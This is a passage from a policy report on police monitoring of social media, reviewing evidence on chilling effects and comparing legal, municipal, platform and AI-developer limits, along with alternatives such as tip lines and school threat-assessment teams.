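Protest organizers who sue over police surveillance usually have to prove that being watched injured them, which the activists in *Laird* failed to do. In Memphis nobody needed to prove this, because the city had promised in a 1978 court settlement not to gather political intelligence. Forty years later a federal judge found that police had broken the promise, among other things by using a fake Facebook account to befriend activists.

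### Does monitoring silence people?

The chilling-effect argument has four premises.

1. People believe that officials are reading their posts.
2. Some of them hold back as a result.
3. What they hold back is lawful.
4. The loss is greater than the harm that monitoring prevents.

A completely secret program would silence nobody, so the first premise depends on people knowing about the monitoring. ICE's contractors had orders never to reveal in their searches that they worked for ICE, and many users probably learned of the monitoring only from the news. But someone who receives a warning notice learns exactly who was reading, and everybody who hears about the notice can imagine getting one.

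Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect on whether monitoring deters speech. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2017) surveyed more than 1,200 American internet users, and 62 percent said that government monitoring would make them less likely to write about certain topics online. People asked what they would do may understate or exaggerate their reactions. Dawinder Sidhu (2007) instead asked 311 Muslim Americans whether they had changed how they used the internet after the September 11 attacks out of concern about surveillance, and only about 8 percent said yes. The surveys differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure exaggeration, but it is large, and Sidhu's respondents had more cause for concern than most.

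In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. Some had first read a notice reminding them that the government may monitor what they do online. She then asked what they thought, what they believed most Americans thought, and how willing they were to comment on the post or share it. The reminder mainly affected people who considered surveillance justified. They became less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them. People who firmly opposed surveillance were largely unaffected.

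This result is surprising, because the opponents would seem more likely to be frightened. It suggests that monitoring may first silence people with moderate or conformist instincts while the angriest keep talking, which would make online debate less representative and would not help police much. But the participants only reported what they were willing to do about a fictional post, minutes after reading a notice.

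Records of behavior are better evidence than people's own accounts of it. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. After Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how widely the National Security Agency collected internet data, views fell by about a fifth and the trend changed from rising to falling. Comparison articles on other subjects showed no similar drop.

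The study's main advantage is that it did not rely on people reporting their feelings. However, total views do not show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before the revelations, so some of the fall in views may have come from readers losing interest in terrorism. The study also measured reading, while the dispute over police monitoring is mostly about speaking.

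Other evidence suggests that such effects fade. Sören Preibusch (2015) examined search and browsing data and found that the Snowden revelations produced only a limited and brief rise in interest in privacy. He measured interest in privacy rather than willingness to speak, so his finding does not contradict Penney's. But it is evidence against the idea that one news story, such as the one about ICE, will change behavior for years.

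Punishment has stronger effects than monitoring, though not always the intended ones. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) studied hundreds of millions of tweets around the imprisonment of well-known Saudis. The prisoners criticized the state less after their release, but their followers did not, and some became more critical. Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues (2024) conducted interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe and found deeper damage among activists, who described censoring themselves and distrusting people they worked with. The people in both studies live under governments that jail opponents, so the results apply only partly to American cities.

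The ICE cases show both reactions. Streever says he censored himself, and Gonyea displayed her notice in her kitchen. But people completely silenced by a visit do not sue or talk to reporters, so the known cases underrepresent them. Defenders of monitoring face the same difficulty, because attacks that never happened are as hard to count as posts that were never written.

The third premise is only partly true. In later research, Stoycheff and her colleagues (2019) found that awareness of government surveillance reduced people's intentions both to break the law online and to take part in politics. If surveillance deters some threats, that is a benefit. Better targeting would keep more of this benefit, since people can avoid making threats much more easily than they can avoid having negative opinions.

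### Threats silence people too

Supporters of monitoring can reasonably answer the fourth premise by pointing out that speech also suffers when police ignore threats. The singer in *Counterman* canceled performances because of a stranger's messages. In a 2017 poll for Amnesty International of women in eight countries, about a third of those who had experienced online abuse said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. The poll relies on self-reports, a weakness it shares with Penney's survey, so it would be inconsistent to believe one and dismiss the other.

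The reply justifies acting on threats, but not everything ICE asked for. Police help a person frightened by a threat by finding its author, and a record of who has been rude about an agency doesn't help them do that. It also matters who is afraid of whom, because an ICE officer with a credible threat against his family can call on investigators, subpoenas and prosecutors, while someone afraid of ICE has to rely on a lawsuit, which can proceed only if a court agrees that she has standing.

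In the Colorado case, the singer received the messages directly, so she needed police to act on them rather than a program to find them.

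## Rules that could govern police monitoring

American courts let police read public posts, and people can rarely sue police merely for watching them. Any tighter limits would have to come from legislators, city councils, police departments or the companies that hold the data. Their strictest option is to ban certain kinds of prediction.

### Europe's ban on predicting who will offend

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids companies to sell, and anyone to use, an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behavior, reliability or movements. The reasoning is that people should be held responsible for what they have done, not for what a program predicts they will do.

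According to examples in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car is presumably illegal. A system that rates children by the risk scores of their siblings and friends, and leads police to register and inspect them, is probably illegal too. This second system resembles the friend-list formula that gave Danny's classmate three times Danny's score because he had fewer friends. A European police force could not rely on such a score alone.

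The word "solely" limits the ban, which may not apply if the assessment also uses other evidence that is real and substantial. The ban never applies when AI supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. In the Commission's example, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they joined dark-web chats about buying guns, and then use AI to combine a crime map with the movements of the suspects' cars.

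The guidelines do not discuss threatening posts, but the ban probably does not cover threat detection, because a classifier that flags Danny's two sentences is evaluating something he did. It is less clear whether the ban covers gang databases. A police force that treats an emoji as an admission of gang membership would no doubt claim that the emoji is a verifiable fact, and a court would have to decide whether it is.

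The EU AI Act's partial ban on predictive policing doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, unless the system uses a neighborhood's score to rate someone who lives there. Fair Trials, which campaigns for fair criminal justice, objects in *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act* that police across Europe use these forecasts and that they reinforce discrimination. The European Parliament had voted for a stronger ban. The act also exempts systems that agencies use only for national security (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*), but a product sold for both policing and national security has to comply.

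Person scores that the ban doesn't cover count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as oversight by trained staff who can stop the system. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties for law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A police force that bought a person score this year may therefore have none of these duties until 2030, though European data protection law still applies to it.

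The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025), from the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that police across Europe still use software to forecast crime and profile people. Much of that is probably legal because the ban is narrow. The European Commission says its guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what the ban covers.

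The ban rightly targets scores built from a person's relatives, friends and address, the weakest kind of prediction police have. Its main flaw is that a vendor may be able to avoid it by adding one more input to the score. Older laws may restrict vendors that copy personal data more than the ban does. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, which collects photographs of faces from the internet, more than €30 million. It rejected the company's argument that helping to fight crime gave it a legitimate interest in the data.

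### A proposed American ban on sentiment analysis

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI to analyze sentiment across whole populations' online speech. Under the proposal, police could still use public posts to trace a suspect, but could not scan everyone's posts to see who holds which opinion.

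The proposal would have stopped ICE, which is federally funded, from paying contractors to sort posts about the agency into positive, neutral and negative. Analysts would have lost little, since knowing that a post is negative barely helps them find a threat. The proposal would also have settled a problem that courts have left open, because nobody would have had to prove that the scanning had injured them.

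Congress has strong influence over city police through federal funding. Police1 describes a 2026 bill that would use this influence to restrict cameras that read license plates. Departments would have to stop operating systems that federal money supports, but could keep systems they pay for themselves. The sentiment proposal is broader because it would cover every tool of any department that takes federal money.

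Sentiment analysis is hard to define in a rule that restricts it. Software that labels posts "positive", "negative" or "threatening" detects both sentiment and threats, so a vendor could avoid a narrow definition by dropping the first two labels and keep selling the product. A broad definition might forbid even a daily count of angry posts without names, which is the least intrusive use. A better rule might forbid police to link an opinion to a person, whatever the software is called.

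Some American cities restrict forecasts of where crime will happen more than Europe does. Santa Cruz, California, an early customer of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. Such a ban ends the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated for Oakland, but departments still have to decide where to send patrols. The hot-spot maps they would otherwise use were no fairer in most of the Baltimore simulations.

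### Suspicion before sustained monitoring

A less drastic rule would let police monitor people once they had enough evidence, usually reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that suggest someone is involved in a crime. This standard requires less evidence than probable cause.

Some American police already work under this standard. A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, covers criminal intelligence databases that agencies share and run with certain federal grants. Agencies may keep information about a person in these databases only on reasonable suspicion. They may not record political or religious views that have no direct connection to the suspected crime, and they must remove an entry after five years unless someone reviews and confirms it.

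The regulation covers what police store, not what they look at, and it still has to be enforced. Boston's intelligence center takes federal money and runs the city's gang database, which, according to the Brennan Center, includes people whom police listed only for wearing Chicago Bulls clothes or certain brands of sneaker. Before the November 2024 election, the Boston center circulated reports in which it began by saying it had no information about a specific, credible threat. One described somebody in Tennessee who had tried to fly an armed drone into an energy facility.

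New York has a looser threshold for political investigations, the result of *Handschu*, a lawsuit that activists brought in 1971. Under a 2003 ruling, police need information that indicates "the possibility of criminal activity" before they investigate a political group, according to *Mining Social Media Data for Policing, the Ethical Way*, an article from Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard program on city government. After the department's surveillance of Muslims came to light, a 2017 settlement put a civilian lawyer on the committee that reviews such investigations.

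If a threshold applied to social media, police could still take a quick look at an account without meeting it. An officer who heard about Danny's post could open his account and see the game schedule, but she would need written grounds to follow him for weeks. The Lowell detective, who tried to befriend as many people as he could on Snapchat, would have had to stop. The FBI could still have acted before January 6, because a tip that a named group was coming to Washington to kill people is clearly enough for reasonable suspicion.

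Critics of mass monitoring favor such a rule to protect liberty, but it would also make alerts more precise, because attackers would make up a larger share of the people monitored. The objection is that it would miss attackers nobody reported.

Requiring a warrant would be stricter. Judges issue warrants only on probable cause, which an officer looking at one ambiguous post almost never has, so requiring one for ordinary monitoring would effectively ban it. The requirement makes more sense for large archives, because police who want ten years of someone's posts, including deleted ones, usually suspect that person of something specific and have time to ask a judge.

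The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it makes an exception for records pertinent to authorized law enforcement. An agency that treats all criticism of itself as relevant to threats can use that exception to keep records of a great deal of protected speech.

### Aliases, old posts and children

Police could keep using undercover accounts under certain conditions. An officer might need a supervisor's approval for each alias and a written reason for each friend request, and the software could log what the officer views. The Brennan Center wants Boston, which lacks such rules, to publish and enforce them. If Boston had kept a log, the judge who asked whom the gang unit was trying to attract could have consulted it. The police feared that disclosure would endanger informants, but a confidential log that an auditor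 or judge can inspect would address most of that concern.

A deletion period limits how police can use old posts in hindsight. Danny's joke loses its value as a warning when the game ends, so a department could erase it within a month unless it had opened a case. A period that short could miss attackers who prepare slowly. The Buffalo gunman posted about his plans for months, and the Dayton gunman wrote his list of classmates ten years before his attack. A one-year limit would keep posts like the Buffalo gunman's and lose evidence like the Dayton gunman's list, but such lists are too common to predict an attack. The limit also has to bind the vendor, or the department could buy a deleted post again the next morning.

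Rules for monitoring children are harder to write because software misreads young people most, and young attackers are the most likely to give warning. A rule that stopped police from reading teenagers' threats would ignore the best evidence for monitoring. It would be better to regulate what police do after reading them. Officers could be required to call the school or a parent before visiting, read the earlier messages before arresting anyone, and stay off minors' friend lists unless a judge agrees. Under these rules, the 13-year-old in Tennessee would have gone home that afternoon, unless something else in the chat had suggested a plan. But the state's law required schools to report threats to the police immediately, so legislators would have to change that too.

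### Approval by a city council

More than twenty American cities and counties, including Seattle and Oakland, require police to get the approval of elected officials before they buy or use surveillance technology. The ACLU has promoted these ordinances. New York's version is weaker because it requires police to publish a policy on each tool but gives the city council no vote.

A public hearing can expose problems with a monitoring tool without an audit, as one did in Fresno, California. Police there used Beware, a product that rated residents and addresses green, yellow or red, based partly on residents' social media posts. At a hearing in 2015, council member Clinton Olivier asked for his own rating. He was rated green, but his house was rated yellow, possibly because of a previous occupant.

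In an interview with Data-Smart City Solutions, law professor Fred Cate suggests a review board that would ask a police department whether a monitoring tool works, whether its correlations make sense and whether anyone independent was involved in testing it. Boston's police would have had to explain to such a board how #MuslimLivesMatter, one of their search terms, related to terrorism.

Cate also favors data over officers' instincts, so he does not oppose monitoring. Spitler, who is more critical, points to San José, California, whose AI principles cover every city department, including the police.

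Requiring cities to approve monitoring tools leaves a growing gap. The Lowell detective used Snapchat, which is free, and an officer can paste a teenager's posts into a general chatbot that the city bought for writing emails. To close the gap, cities would have to approve uses as well as products, which is much harder to enforce.

### Inventories, audits, notice and appeal

An inventory is a public list of the tools police use and what they use them for. New Yorkers could have learned from one whether a classifier screens their posts, which the NYPD's policy leaves unclear. Police worry that offenders will learn how to avoid detection, which is a fair reason to withhold a list of keywords but not the fact that the software exists.

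The English city of Bristol is an example of the harm secrecy can do. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), a post for the civil liberties group Liberty, describes a database that the city council and local police built with information on more than 90 percent of the population, including mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. It gave risk scores to adults and children. The authorities quietly dropped two of the models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate. The police said an ethics group reviewed their AI, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had not met, because no potential ethical issue had come up with any model.

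Audits can find errors that a list cannot. In the Netherlands, an investigation of OxRec, a program that predicts reoffending, found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Probation officers were using it about 44,000 times a year, and the justice ministry told them to fix it or stop using it. In Corvallis, someone reading one month's alerts for an hour would have found the weather bot.

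Threat detection is harder to audit than many other tools because someone has to judge what each writer meant, whereas a facial recognition test can use photographs of people whose names the tester knows. These judgments can be disputed, as when local experts in Chicago later rejected some of the labels on the tweets that Patton's team had collected. Auditors should therefore have local readers label the posts, include a sample of posts that the software did not flag, and publish results by dialect and age. These steps are inexpensive compared with the monitoring contracts.

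A notice and appeal rule would protect the people police label. It would require a department to tell people when it had labeled them, show them the evidence and let somebody outside the unit decide the appeal, as California requires for minors in its gang database. Without such a rule, one of the men suing New York learned of his label only because of a police bulletin board. Police object that notice would warn real suspects. Sometimes it would, so they could delay it while an investigation is active, as long as the delay has an end date.

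In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before use, assess their effects and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies can grant themselves waivers, and the rules do not apply to city police.

### Britain's argument over waiting for a law

In June 2026 Mark Rowley, the commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, argued that forces should not have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. He said policing would fail if it were not "allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology", according to AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

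Cardoso, replying for Liberty, agreed with him about the waiting, since Parliament cannot pass a new law for every product. But she concluded that Britain needs one general law for police technology, with a regulator strong enough to apply it to whatever comes next. All the police chiefs in England and Wales signed a voluntary covenant on AI in 2023, but she thinks they have not kept it. A research project has mapped more than 70 AI tools in use across their forces.

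The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Rowley's argument is a good one against a separate law for each tool but a weak one against a general law. He could still object that a general law written now would fit future tools badly, as most laws about technology do, but police already work under general rules on searches and interviews that nobody rewrites when a new phone comes out.

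Cardoso's best example is a case that requiring approval for tools would not have caught. In 2025 West Midlands Police had fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv banned from a match in Birmingham. The force's forecast of disorder relied on false intelligence that Microsoft's Copilot, an ordinary office assistant, had generated and that officers had not properly checked.

PoliceAI, a national center for AI in policing, opened on June 10, 2026, with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). *A new chapter for AI in policing*, by the trade association techUK, explains that the College of Policing hosts the center, which serves all 43 forces in England and Wales. The center is to test products, offer the good ones to every force and run a public registry of what each force uses. This could be very useful, but the center's job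 is also to spread AI through the police. Because its success depends on forces adopting tools, it is badly placed to refuse them. Liberty wants it to have regulatory powers.

In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a separate, independent body to oversee police use of "current and future technologies". In extreme cases, the body could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The government also promised a legal code of practice and independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

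These are still plans, and the only specific law proposed is on facial recognition. Whether the watchdog will look at social media monitoring depends on how Parliament defines its remit. If the remit includes it, the Metropolitan Police's Project Alpha would be an obvious place to start. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, opened an inquiry on November 25 into what governance police technology needs, and is taking evidence until February 3 (*New inquiry*, 2026).

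### How the platforms cut off Geofeedia

Companies imposed the most dramatic limit on police monitoring in the United States. Geofeedia sold police a map of live posts, drawn from data feeds that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter offered to software developers. During a surfing contest in 2015, police in Huntington Beach, California, used it to watch posts from around parking garages for words like "gun" and "fight" and sent patrols to check. Data-Smart City Solutions calls this use relatively successful.

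In 2016 the ACLU of California published police records showing that departments had used social media monitoring products to follow protests after the deaths of Michael Brown and Freddie Gray, two Black men killed in encounters with police. Other records indicated that Geofeedia aimed, among other things, to get around Facebook's privacy options. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter revoked Geofeedia's access to their data feeds, and Snaptrends and Media Sonar lost access too. In 2017 Facebook and Instagram barred all developers from using their data for surveillance.

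Social media platforms still have strict written rules on surveillance. Meta forbids developers to use its data for surveillance, which includes processing information about people, groups or events for law enforcement. X, formerly Twitter, forbids developers to track users or monitor protests. Facebook also bans fake accounts, with no exception for police, as it told the Memphis police in 2018.

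Vendors have kept operating despite these restrictions in several ways. Some hold a license, like Dataminr, which gets posts from X and describes its alerts as news, not surveillance. Others skip the official feeds and copy what any visitor can see. When Meta sued one company for this, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Meta's terms did not stop the company from collecting public data while logged out. Others allegedly break the platforms' rules. Meta sued Voyager Labs in 2023, accusing it of using more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from some 600,000 people. Voyager is one of the two vendors that help the NYPD monitor New Yorkers.

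A platform can set rules in a day, while a legislature takes years, and the platform's rules apply to every police department at once. But the people affected can't vote on the rules or appeal them, and a new owner can change them overnight. The cutoff ended police monitoring of parking garages as well as protests.

### What AI developers forbid

Developers of language models are now in a similar position, because a vendor that wants a model to read posts usually has to rent one. Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited predictive policing and tracking people's communications without their consent. OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited predicting whether an individual will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. That wording is nearly the same as the European ban's and has the same gap. ICE's request for psychological profiles and signs of a "proclivity for violence" would conflict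 with either policy, but an alert about Danny's post might be allowed under OpenAI's.

Developers sometimes enforce these rules. In February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts whose users had worked on a tool for monitoring Western social media, apparently to report on protests to the Chinese authorities.

Such rules are harder for a developer to enforce against its own government. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by declining to let contractors for agencies such as the FBI and ICE use its models for surveillance. The dispute widened in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary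 moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and, after criticism, added language against domestic surveillance.

A developer that accepts an "all lawful purposes" standard gives up any say over the bulk collection of public social media posts, which is almost certainly lawful in the United States. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses surveillance, while a company's managers do not in the same way, which is a good reason for Congress to write the limits. Until it does, the only limits will be any that developers set.

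Developers cannot enforce their terms of use on models whose weights anyone can download. Nguyen and colleagues tuned three such models to detect threats, and a police vendor could do the same on its own computers.

### Tip lines, threat assessment and outreach

Police can get some of what they want from monitoring through tip lines instead, which collect reports from the classmates and coworkers who hear most warnings. A study of North Carolina's anonymous school tip system, published in *Pediatrics* in 2024, covered about 18,000 tips over four years, about one in ten of which concerned guns. According to the program's own records, the tips helped to stop six planned school attacks. Nobody can fully verify that an attack was prevented, but no comparable count exists for monitoring software. Tip lines work only if someone follows up, and callers' warnings about the Parkland gunman were not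 properly followed up.

A school threat-assessment team, usually an administrator, a counselor, a psychologist and a police officer, decides how to respond to a warning. In the best-known model, from the University of Virginia, the team first separates "transient" threats, such as jokes and outbursts that an explanation or apology can settle, from "substantive" ones that suggest a continuing intent to harm. A team using this model would have classified Danny's post as transient and closed the case after one conversation with his coach.

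Dewey Cornell and colleagues tested the model in 2012 in a randomized trial across 40 schools, following 201 students who had made threats. Students in the schools that used it had about four times the odds of receiving counseling and about a third the odds of a long suspension. Attacks are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether the teams prevent them, but the trial does show that schools can treat most threats more gently without ignoring them. The main objection is that schools can also use a team to keep files on difficult children, so teams need their own limits on records.

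Patton's team built its classifiers for outreach workers, who know the neighborhoods and can talk to a grieving teenager before a quarrel turns into a shooting. Chicago's schools ran a related program that searched students' public posts for signs of gang conflict and then called the students in. The University of Chicago Crime Lab reported in 2019 that students in participating schools had fewer suspensions and were less likely to be shot than those in similar schools. However, the participating schools were not chosen at random. The program also worked with the police, so it was not really an alternative to them.

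The Crime Lab has stronger evidence on READI Chicago, which offered men at high risk an 18-month job and therapy. It randomly assigned 2,456 men, some identified by an algorithm and others by outreach workers, to either the offer or a control group. The control group suffered 11 shootings or killings per 100 men in 20 months. Few systems that scan the public will cover a population with a rate that high.

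On the trial's main measure, an index of serious violence, the program made no statistically significant difference. Among men whom outreach workers had referred, however, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and the number who were shot or killed fell by 43 percent. The researchers had planned in advance to examine that group, which makes the result more credible, but a second trial would be valuable. Within the group, the gains were concentrated among men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk. Scoring individuals may therefore do some good when a high score leads to a job offer, and at worst a false positive gives a job to a man who would not have shot anyone.

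READI did not involve reading anyone's posts. None of these programs would have found the Pittsburgh attacker, who told nobody. They are also slow and depend on trust, which outreach workers lose if their notes reach the police.

### The options compared

| Option | Where it exists | Effect in an earlier case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting offenses solely from profiling | European Union | Rules out a score built from friend lists alone | Other evidence takes a system outside it; no enforcement announced by early 2026 |
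| Ban on population-wide sentiment analysis | Proposed to Congress | Ends ICE's sorting of posts by attitude | Hard to define |
| Ban on place forecasts | Santa Cruz | Ends the Oakland feedback loop | Patrols may follow maps that are no fairer |
| Reasonable suspicion before sustained monitoring | Federally funded shared databases, for storage only | Stops the Lowell detective; leaves the January 6 tips usable | Misses attackers nobody reported |
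| Warrant for large archives | Nowhere, for public posts | Protects Danny's ten-year record | Slows some investigations |
| Logged aliases and deletion dates | Parts of some police rules | Shows whom Boston's gang unit befriended | Vendors may keep their own copies |
| Limits on police action against minors | California, for its gang database | Sends the Tennessee girl home | State laws may require immediate reports |
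| Approval by elected officials | Seattle, Oakland and others | Puts Boston's keywords in front of a board | Misses free accounts and general chatbots |
| Inventories and audits | New York in part; planned in Britain | Finds the Corvallis weather bot | True answers are hard to establish for threats |
| Notice and appeal | California, for minors | Replaces the bulletin board in New York | Can warn real suspects |
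| Platform and AI developer terms | Meta, X, OpenAI, Anthropic | Cut off Geofeedia | No public control; scrapers and downloadable models escape |
| Tip lines, assessment teams and outreach | Many schools and cities | Settles Danny's post with a conversation | Misses people who tell nobody |
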